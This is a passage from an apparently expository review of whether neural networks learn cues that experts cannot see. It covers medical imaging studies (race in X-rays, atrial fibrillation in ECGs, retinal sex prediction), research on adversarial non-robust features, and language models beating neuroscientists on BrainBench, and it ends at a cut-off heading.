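To find out where the information was, researchers ablated the images instead of the network. They trained new networks on the altered images, and the accuracy of these networks shows how much information the images still contain. They also altered only the test images, but a drop in accuracy in that case may just mean that the network has never seen images like these.

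The table gives results for one collection of chest X-rays, except for the clipping test, which covers two. The figures for the nine squares are for telling White patients from others. They come from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study.

| Change to the images | Network trained on altered images? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | Yes | Above 0.95 |
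| Bright pixels clipped to hide bone density | Yes | 0.960 and 0.945 (Black patients) |
| One of nine squares blanked out | Yes | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Only one of nine squares kept | Yes | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Noise added | No | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Image blurred | No | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Regions highlighted by attention maps covered | No | At least 0.67 |

Blanking out any single square made almost no difference, but the other squares may contain the same information. Keeping only one square was more informative. Any square from the top row gave an AUC of at least 0.87, while the bottom middle square gave only 0.60.

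Gichoya and colleagues also filtered the images before training new networks. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Low-pass filtering reduced accuracy substantially only when it blurred the images severely. After strong high-pass filtering, the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise the images as X-rays, but networks trained on them still identified race well.

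### Matching patients on suspected causes

The networks might have predicted race from something else that differs between racial groups, such as body size or disease. One test is to predict race from those factors alone. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diseases recorded for each X-ray gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached only 0.65, far below the networks' figures.

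Another way to test a suspected cause is to compare patients who are similar in that respect. Within groups of patients with similar body mass index, the networks' AUC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, it was between 0.91 and 0.95.

When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with the same distribution of disease in each group, the AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well with their other tests. They list this result in their main text but don't discuss it there. Equalising the groups may have left far fewer images for training. Disease may also matter more than the other tests suggest, since those tests used 14 broad labels, and an X-ray shows much more about a patient's health than a label does.

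A technical cause could also explain why the information seems to be everywhere in the image, because a machine's settings can affect every pixel, while an anatomical difference is more likely to be in one place. If hospitals tended to use different machines for different groups of patients, a network could learn to identify the group by recognising the machine. But Gichoya and colleagues found that their networks still worked when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. They couldn't identify any feature that explained the result.

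An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.66 for predicting race in a set of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the way Jabbour's team reused a network trained on other data may have lowered the accuracy.

A network may also encode race without being trained to predict it. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, kept its weights fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients. Like any probe, this doesn't show that the network uses the information to detect disease.

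### Atrial fibrillation in a normal heartbeat

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often comes and goes and is associated with strokes. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, can miss it if the heart is beating normally at the time.

Attia and colleagues (2019) trained a network to identify these patients from ten-second ECGs with a normal rhythm. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular diseases*, they used nearly 500,000 recordings for training. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* gives an AUC of 0.87 for a single ECG. The network detected the condition in 79% of patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 79.5% of those who did not.

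Of the patients tested, 8.4% had atrial fibrillation, or 84 in every 1,000. The network would flag about 66 of those 84, along with about 188 of the 916 patients without the condition. Only about one in four flagged patients would have atrial fibrillation, but doctors would otherwise have no reason to suspect it from these ECGs.

In a later trial by Noseworthy and colleagues, about 1,000 patients at risk of a stroke wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. The monitors found atrial fibrillation in 7.6% of the patients the network had rated high-risk and 1.6% of those it had rated low-risk. Over a median of 9.9 months, doctors diagnosed the condition in 10.6% of the high-risk patients in the trial, compared with 3.6% of similar patients who received usual care. This comparison is weaker evidence for the network, because wearing a monitor would have led to more diagnoses anyway.

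Early disease in the atria, the heart's upper chambers, may slightly change the ECG even when the rhythm is normal. *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation*, a review from January 2026, describes this idea, which is a plausible explanation for the signal but doesn't identify which part of the trace a cardiologist should look at.

The signal could also be partly an after-effect of an earlier episode. *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG* (Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues, 2022) found accuracy was especially high when the data included ECGs taken after the recording that first showed the irregular rhythm. An after-effect would still help doctors find patients, but it would be less useful as an early warning.

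Predicting *future* atrial fibrillation largely avoids this problem, although some patients may already have had unrecorded episodes. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* (Mrak, Naji and Dinevski, 2026) reviews studies of both tasks. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular diseases* describes a study of future cases in which Khurshid and colleagues followed patients for five years. They found that a network's reading of the ECG added useful information to CHARGE-AF, an established risk score.

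It is still unclear how much the networks add to scores like CHARGE-AF, as Tarabanis, Koesmahargyo and colleagues noted in a 2025 conference abstract, *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Sinus Electrocardiograms for the Detection of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation*. The 2019 result is still the usual reference point. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood*, from August 2026, calls it a landmark and asks why some patients with confirmed atrial fibrillation get low AI scores.

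### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from signs of damage on an X-ray, but these grades poorly predict how much pain a patient has. Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* that this might be because earlier analyses had left out the features that best distinguish painful knees.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' own pain scores instead of radiologists' grades. A network trained to copy the grades would have been unlikely to learn anything that the grading system ignores. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the training set had 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and the validation set had 11,320 from another 1,295. During training, the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look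 for.

The researchers were particularly interested in differences in pain between racial and socioeconomic groups, and measured how much of each difference remained between patients whose knees had the same severity score. As an example with invented figures, suppose Black patients report 10 points more pain than other patients on average. If the gap is 9 points after adjusting for the radiologists' grade, the grade explains one point of it. If the gap is 6 points after adjusting for the network's score, the network's score explains four points. The extra three points would suggest that the X-rays show a cause of pain that the standard grade leaves out.

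But a network could also close the gap by recognising race and predicting more pain for every Black patient, without finding anything wrong with their knees. *Reading Race* gives some evidence against this. It mentions an earlier knee X-ray network, apparently the one by Pierson and colleagues, that couldn't identify patients' race. Researchers could test this more directly by checking whether the network's score predicts which patients within each racial group have more pain.

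According to *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis*, Chang and colleagues trained a network to distinguish painful knees from painless ones in MRI scans, and it reached an AUC of 0.808. In most of the painful knees, the regions it relied on showed fluid and inflammation in the joint. Doctors already know this as effusion-synovitis, so the network seems to have relied mainly on a known feature. MRI shows soft tissue much better than X-rays do, so we can't infer from this what Pierson's network found.

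### Shortcuts

A medical network can also score well by using a shortcut. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 30% of the scans from the first hospital and 2% of those from the second. If the network recognised only the hospital, perhaps from a label in the corner of the scan, and gave every scan from the first hospital a higher score, its AUC would be about 0.76. At a third hospital, where every scan has the same kind of label, its AUC would fall to 0.5.

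Something similar happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic with networks that detected the disease from chest X-rays. Slides published by the National Academies describe an audit of these networks by DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues (2021). Clear lower lungs counted against a COVID-19 diagnosis, which makes medical sense, but so did medical devices and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is left or right. According to the slides, the models in six published papers and hundreds of related models had learned shortcuts.

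Testing a network at a new hospital can expose a shortcut if the shortcut doesn't work there. But if hospitals everywhere tend to use a particular machine for their sickest patients, a network that recognises the machine could pass the test at all of them.

A network's accuracy can drop at a new site for reasons other than its use of a shortcut. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* was 86.5% accurate on new photographs from UK Biobank but only 78.6% accurate at an eye hospital. At the hospital, it was 85.4% accurate on healthy eyes and 69.4% accurate on eyes with disease of the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from disease, which may hide or change the features that the network uses. The hospital supplied only 252 photographs, so its percentages are rough.

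### Teaching doctors what a network found

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, published in 2023, tried to turn the retinal signal for sex into something that doctors could use. They worked in four stages:

1. They trained a network on healthy eyes, so that it couldn't use differences in disease. They had only about 3,300 training photographs, and the network's AUC was 0.66 on photographs from a public dataset and 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital.
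2. They looked for ideas in attention maps and in photographs altered to make the network's output more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these images, the researchers wrote down 14 specific differences to test.
3. They measured these 14 features in 100 new photographs. Nine differed significantly between the sexes in the expected direction.
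4. They measured the nine again in another 400 photographs, and five differences held up.

The table shows the size of the difference for those five features and for two of the four that failed. Each figure is the gap between the male and female averages divided by the typical spread within each sex.

| Feature | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More branching points in male vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
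| More vessel branches in males | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the male optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in males | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More of the upper outer retina covered by vessels in males | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc in males | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More of the whole retina covered by vessels in males | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every difference in the table shrank in the larger set. This is common when researchers keep only the significant results from a small sample, because some of those results reached significance by luck. Without the last stage, Delavari and colleagues would have reported nine findings, most with differences that were far too large.

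The evidence is stronger for some of the five confirmed features than for others. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which are reasonable because the researchers had predicted the direction of each difference. With two-sided tests, the results for vessel length and coverage would not have been significant. Some patients also supplied more than one photograph, so there were fewer independent cases than photographs.

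Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists with pairs of photographs, one of a male eye and one of a female eye. The ophthalmologists picked the male eye 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, in which they read descriptions of the features and practised on 50 pairs with feedback, they were right 65.9% of the time. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%, so medical training gave the ophthalmologists no advantage.

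The expected score on such pairs equals the AUC, so after training, people were about as accurate as this network had been on the public photographs, but still far below the 97% that Poplin's network would be expected to score.

The features may not explain the whole improvement. If each one varies in a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, then

expected score = Φ(d/√2), where d = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

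Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the sizes of the differences, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The number of branching points alone gives an expected score of 58%. Combining all five features gives 65%, but the formula for d assumes that the features are independent. The real figure must be lower, because the number of branching points, the number of branches and the total vessel length largely measure the same thing. The participants may therefore have learned something else from the practice pairs, or the test photographs may have shown larger differences. A comparison group that practised with feedback but never read the descriptions would help show how much the descriptions contributed.

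### More recent searches for biomarkers

In 2025, members of the same team used a similar approach to look for signs of diabetic eye disease that differ between men and women. Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness risk prevention* reports that they matched the male and female groups for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, so the network couldn't tell the sexes apart just because one group was older or sicker.

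*Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery* (2024) describes a model that, without being given any diagnoses, grouped scans of eyes with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. The groups suggested biomarkers that aren't in the established grading systems.

Anomaly detection, which looks for unusual parts of an image, has mostly found signs that doctors already knew. In May 2026, Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues concluded in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* that these methods can recover established retinal biomarkers without labels from doctors. But the methods work best for signs with strong contrast and clear edges, and still have trouble with subtle ones. This seriously limits their use for finding signs that doctors have overlooked, which are probably subtle too.

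### Features, weak cues and shortcuts in the four cases

The signal for sex in the retina is probably a sum of many weak cues. Delavari and colleagues found a few cues that doctors can name, but each is far too weak to explain an AUC of 0.97. By the formula above, reaching that AUC would take about 120 independent cues as weak as the darkness around the optic disc. The real number could be much smaller if some cues are stronger, or larger if they overlap.

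Known measurements explain part of the signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes the same team's earlier work, which combined measurements such as blood vessel angles, optic disc shape and the colour around the disc to judge sex. The AUC was 0.78 in young adults.

People can also combine weak cues without being able to list them. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* gives the example of recognising a face as male or female, which people do easily from many signs that are each unreliable. Years of practice with feedback might let people do the same with retinas, so 15 minutes of training can't show how much they could learn. A network would still have the advantage of weighing the cues the same way every time.

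The cause of the race signal is less clear. Models can also detect race in images from other hospitals, which suggests they don't rely only on a shortcut specific to one hospital. They can detect it from most parts of the image, which suggests many cues or one that affects the whole image, but nobody has identified even a few of these cues. The AUC was lower after equalising disease, so some of the signal may come from illness, but it is unclear how much.

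For atrial fibrillation, the evidence suggests that the network detects a real change in the heart that doctors haven't yet learned to see in a normal-looking ECG. The results for future cases and the monitoring trial make a purely accidental shortcut unlikely. The signal could still be one distinctive change or many small ones. For knee pain, the MRI result suggests that the signal may include a feature doctors could name once they knew where to look, though Pierson's network could have found something different.

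These cases support the modest version of the representation account, in which a model has useful knowledge that experts lack. They give much less support to the idea that people couldn't learn that knowledge. Computation mattered during training, because the networks learned their cues by comparing far more images than a doctor could study closely. Using those cues on a new patient doesn't take a long calculation.

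## Image patterns that predict well but that people cannot recognise

Nobody knows exactly what most of the cues used by medical networks are, so it is hard to say whether doctors could learn them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues ran a more controlled test with everyday photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They built training sets in which the patterns that matched the labels were too faint for people to see, then checked whether a network could learn anything from them.

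The test grew out of research on *adversarial examples*, images altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A network that recognises a dog may call it a cat after changes a person would hardly notice. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these errors can come from patterns that do help to tell dogs from cats. Many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the networks, caused for instance by too little training data.

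### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. Their formulas cover a task with two classes, such as dogs (y = 1) and cats (y = −1), and they scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is *useful* if, for some ρ above 0,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E means the average over all images and their labels. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is *robustly useful* if it still tends to point the right way after the most damaging alteration that the rules allow. For some γ above 0,

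E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is an alteration, and inf means the lowest value that any permitted alteration can produce. The permitted alterations are usually all those below a certain size. A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails the second test even when γ = 0.

Suppose the average y · f is 0.8 for ear shape and 0.6 for some fine texture in the fur. If the worst alteration lowers the first by 0.1 and the second by 1, the average for ear shape is still 0.7, but the average for the texture falls to −0.4, so the texture now tends to indicate the wrong animal.

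A pattern can be highly predictive and still be easy to overwrite. For example, a faint pattern might have an average strength of 0.05 in images of dogs and −0.05 in images of cats, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group. If the values follow a bell curve, their sign identifies the animal correctly more than 99% of the time. But reducing the strength by 0.1 turns a typical dog's value into a typical cat's. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour a recognisable feature such as ear shape over this kind of pattern.

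### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment had five steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Choose a target class t for each training photograph x. Then find the altered photograph x′ that minimises L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. L is the network's error if the right answer were t, so a low value means that the network confidently sees a t.
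3. Label the altered photograph as t.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these photographs and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The size limit ε was 0.5. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so an alteration of this size, spread evenly, would change each number by about 0.009.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one version they chose them at random, so the visible content of a photograph was almost no guide to its label. In the other, they gave each class a fixed target, so that birds were labelled "cat" and deer were labelled "dog". Anyone who learned from what they could see in these photographs would then call every ordinary bird a cat.

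The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in nine classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The results for Restricted ImageNet are harder to interpret, because 118 of its 203 ImageNet categories are dogs, and a network that recognised only dogs could score about 58%.

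The new network could succeed because the altered bird images contained a faint pattern that the first network associated with cats. These images were labelled "cat", so the new network learned the same association. Ordinary cat images also contain this pattern, so the new network recognised many of them despite never having trained on a correctly labelled cat.

The version with fixed targets is more convincing because its visible features lead to the wrong answer. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the new network gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the class suggested by the visible features only 16.2% of the time. As a control, the researchers made the alterations with a network they had trained to resist such changes. This reversed the result, with 5.8% of answers correct and 65.5% following the visible features.

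The researchers didn't test people on these photographs. They base their claim that people can't see the patterns on how small the alterations are and how similar the photographs look before and after.

### Leaks, copied networks and bugs

Goh (2019) tested whether the altered photographs contained visible clues to their new labels in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several comments on the experiment published in the online journal *Distill*. Pushing a bird towards "cat" might make it look very slightly more like a cat, and with random targets the rest of the photograph wouldn't consistently contradict this clue. Goh trained a simple model that could use only ten robust features. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so visible features may explain a good part of the 63.3%. With fixed targets, its accuracy was 6.8%, worse than guessing. A more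 powerful model might find more leakage, but Goh thinks it plausible that non-robust features explain most of the result for fixed targets.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unaltered photographs. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right 63% of the time, then labelled the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Wallace sees both experiments as distillation, because a network's mistakes reveal something about how it makes decisions.

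Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the comparison in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, but argue that the second network learns the first one's features. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on a green background a frog, and the next network would learn from this that green suggests frogs. Anyone can see a green background, so learning from wrong-looking labels doesn't by itself prove that a network used hidden patterns. But in the version with fixed targets, the visible content is misleading, so the correct answers must come mostly from the alterations.

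Some alterations that fool a network contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These caused a newly trained network to give the intended wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for alterations made in the usual way. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these alterations, the new network classified only 2.8% of ordinary photographs correctly. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls those without useful features "adversarial bugs".

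Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has activations. The features overlap, so a small change to the image can disturb many of them. This could explain why networks are so easy to fool, but a full explanation must also account for what the second network learned in the relabelling experiment. In any case, how easily a network can be fooled is a poor measure of how much it relies on patterns that people cannot recognise.

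### Do the patterns help with other kinds of learning?

A pattern can predict labels without carrying much information about the object in the photograph. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They built one set of images that contained only robust features and another that contained only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set by four methods. One method used labels, and the other three used only the images, for example by training the network to fill in missing patches. They then used probes to measure how well each network's activations could classify ordinary photographs.

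On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, networks trained with labels on the non-robust images reached 65% of the accuracy of networks trained the same way on normal images. For contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match differently edited copies of the same image, the figure was 7%. With the robust images, it was 88% for training with labels and 78% for contrastive learning.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They extracted both robust and non-robust features from networks trained with labels, and the robust ones still worked well with other learning methods, so training with labels probably doesn't explain the result by itself. The non-robust patterns therefore look more like clues to particular labels than a deeper understanding of objects. Even as clues, they aren't always useful, as Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024)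 found in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, a study of small networks that learn to recognise a single class.

### Can people sense the alterations?

People may perceive these patterns to some extent. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), participants saw altered images only briefly and in some trials had to choose between two wrong answers. They tended to choose the class that the alteration targeted, which a loss of image quality alone wouldn't explain.

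Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two copies of one photograph, each altered towards a different class, and asked, for example, which copy of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. In the subtlest version, no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. People chose the copy altered towards the named class on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the alterations chose that copy on 85.3% of trials.

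The effect on people was statistically reliable across nearly 400 participants, but a network's choices differed from chance by about 18 times as much. The human effect is so weak that it would do very little to help a person classify photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference, including that people learn to see from richer experience and use their vision for many purposes.

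Studies that also used more conspicuous images disagree about how much people have in common with networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably predict a network's answers, even for images that looked like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers. Participants had apparently been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

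### Do more accurate networks see less like people?

If networks owed their accuracy to patterns that people can't use, we might expect the most accurate networks to resemble people least. Fel and colleagues studied this in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) by comparing the parts of an image that matter most to people with those that matter most to networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which covers the same research, reports a trade-off, in three datasets, between a network's accuracy and its similarity to people.

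Linsley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the brain in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023). The inferotemporal cortex helps primates recognise objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) adds that networks' similarity to primate vision has levelled off, and in some cases fallen, as their accuracy has reached human level.

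These trends don't prove that the best networks depend on unrecognisable patterns. A network might identify a boat from the water around it while a person looks at the hull, but people can easily see both. Newer networks also differ from older ones in design and training data, so their accuracy may not be the reason they are less like people. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring pixels, with a transformer. The two networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.3% and 86.6%, but people found the transformer's alterations more convincing. The transformer relied more on shape, as people do.

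### Convergence between networks

Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the claim that networks represent data more similarly as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. The suggested reason is that they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

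One way to measure this similarity is to compare neighbours. Suppose two networks process the same 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, a researcher lists the ten others that each network represents most similarly to it. If the two lists share four photographs on average, the overlap is 40%, compared with about 1% for unrelated lists. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the photographs.

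*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains how Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence. Similarity scores can rise simply because networks are larger or researchers search many pairs of layers for a good match. Gröger's team shuffled the data to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance. After they corrected for this, overall similarity no longer grew much with network size, but the overlap between neighbours still grew.

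Researchers still disagree about the evidence for convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calculating the correction for the best match across layers may have removed the trend in overall similarity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the apparent agreement between representations may be spurious correlation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging towards. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention the brain only in passing in their original proposal.

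Networks could also become more alike without becoming more like people. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on photographs altered to fool a sixth network. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also the ones such alterations fooled most often, which suggests different networks pick up the same non-robust features. Two networks might therefore agree with each other and with a person that a husky resembles a malamute, but partly because of textures a person would never notice.

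### How much accuracy depends on non-robust features

A network can use these patterns without needing them to outperform people. To find out how much they contribute, researchers can discourage a network from using them and measure the loss in accuracy. The usual method, robust training, minimises

E[max L(x + δ, y)]

For each training image, adversarial training looks for the permitted alteration that causes the largest error, then adjusts the network to give the right answer for the altered image. A feature that a small alteration can reverse is of little use to a network trained this way.

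The table compares ordinary and robust training on unaltered test images. The ImageNet figures come from *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the medical figures come from *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026).

| Test images | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, small alterations in training | 76.2% | 70.4% |
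| ImageNet, larger alterations in training | 76.2% | 62.8% |
| Tissue samples | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% |

Most of the accuracy remains, though on CIFAR-10 the number of errors nearly doubles. Whether a network would still outperform people depends on how well people do on the same images, which none of these three studies reports. If people scored 93% on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network would do better than people and the robust one would do worse, so the lead would depend on non-robust features. If people scored 88%, both networks would do better. Both human scores are invented for illustration.

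The loss in accuracy is only a rough measure of what non-robust features contribute. Ilyas and colleagues point out that robust training needs more data because it discards information, so part of the loss may come from having too few training images. On the other hand, the robust CIFAR-10 network still uses some non-robust features, since its accuracy falls from 90.8% to 70.9% on test images altered to fool it.

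Non-robust features can also mislead a network on ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a robust one, which was trained on images with small alterations. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of ImageNet photographs, and the robust network alone on 4.3%. After fine detail was removed from the photographs that only the robust network had classified correctly, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Some of the disagreements between the networks may be accidents of training, because two ordinary networks would also disagree on some photographs.

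In medicine, the benefit of non-robust features may disappear when image quality changes. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on images with added noise, blur and similar faults. On retinal scans, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 27.7%, while the robustly trained network reached 60.9%. Robust training did better in four of the five medical tasks. An advantage based on non-robust features, like one based on a shortcut, could therefore become a disadvantage at a hospital with a different scanner.

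Robust training doesn't remove every unfamiliar pattern. Networks could still identify race from X-rays after a large reduction in resolution, so some of the signal they used might also remain after small alterations. A network that still beat experts after robust training might therefore be using familiar features, or unfamiliar ones that small alterations don't disrupt.

Everyday photographs are also a poor test of superhuman vision, because people decide the correct labels. A better test would use medical images labelled by biopsy, and would give the same new cases to doctors, an ordinary network and a robust one. If only the ordinary network beat the doctors, its lead would probably depend on non-robust features.

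## Language models: what they have read and how long they compute

A language model works from text that experts can also read, whereas an image network may use patterns too faint for people to see. But the language model has usually been trained on far more text than any expert has read, and it can use more computation when answering to write and check answers much faster than an expert can.

### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

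*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test called BrainBench that measures almost only the benefit of reading. For each of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, a neuroscientist wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but changed the main result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract.

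The 171 neuroscientists who took part were right 63.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The language models averaged 81.4%, and every one of them beat the experts. When the researchers counted only answers from people who rated their own expertise on an item in the top 20%, human accuracy rose to just 66.2%. So the models didn't win simply because specialists were answering questions outside their own subfield.

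The models didn't write any reasoning. The researchers ran both versions of each abstract through a model and calculated the perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ)

Here t is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i given the tokens before it. Suppose a result is four tokens long, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The perplexity is 2.24. If the altered version replaces the second token with one that has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity rises to 3.16. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

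Answer-time compute therefore amounted to reading two short texts. Whatever put the models ahead of the experts was already in the network.

To find out which parts of the abstract mattered, Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences that contained the changed result, and the models did much worse. They also did worse when the researchers replaced some of the surrounding sentences with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models therefore needed the background and methods of that particular study, and weren't just noticing which sentence sounded more natural.

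This doesn't quite prove that the models predicted results from methods. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so the way they introduce a study may hint at what it found. The people who altered the abstracts had instructions to avoid changes that the rest of the text would give away, but subtle hints are hard to remove. The experts saw the same hints, but a model that has read many abstracts may be better at using them.

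Memorisation is a less likely explanation. Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts it, with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but the model predicts it easily, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier papers were more likely to have appeared online before training ended.

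The models and the experts found different items difficult. A model's difficulty ranking had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.75 between two models. The models may use cues that experts don't, as the representation account predicts. But if only a few experts judged each item, their scores would be noisy, and noise alone lowers a correlation. The test could also score a majority vote among experts. If the vote came close to the models' 81%, much of the models' lead would be due to individual experts' inconsistency, as it was for some of Goldberg's psychologists.

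### Small models and reversed text

A model can do well on BrainBench without being trained on text from across the internet. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained small models from scratch on only neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 124 million to 774 million parameters. The smallest roughly matched the human experts, and the largest beat them.

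The training text contained 1.3 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 65,000 hours to read it, or 22 years at eight hours a day. The models went through it five times. They all trained on the same text, but the larger ones were more accurate, so accuracy also depended on the size of the network.

The researchers then trained new models on the text with its characters in reverse order. Nobody could learn neuroscience by reading this way, yet the reversed models did slightly better than the normal ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their difficulty rankings correlated even less with the experts' (0.05, compared with 0.13 for the normal models).

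Reversing the text makes it unreadable for people but keeps the information about which terms occur together. The models' advantage therefore seems to rest on statistical patterns that don't depend on reading in the usual direction. Whether an expert could understand those patterns is less clear. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues suspect that predictions in neuroscience depend on many noisy signals from different subfields. If so, the models' advantage resembles the signal for sex in retinal photographs, where each cue may be easy to explain but there are too many to combine by hand.

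### Persuading people faster

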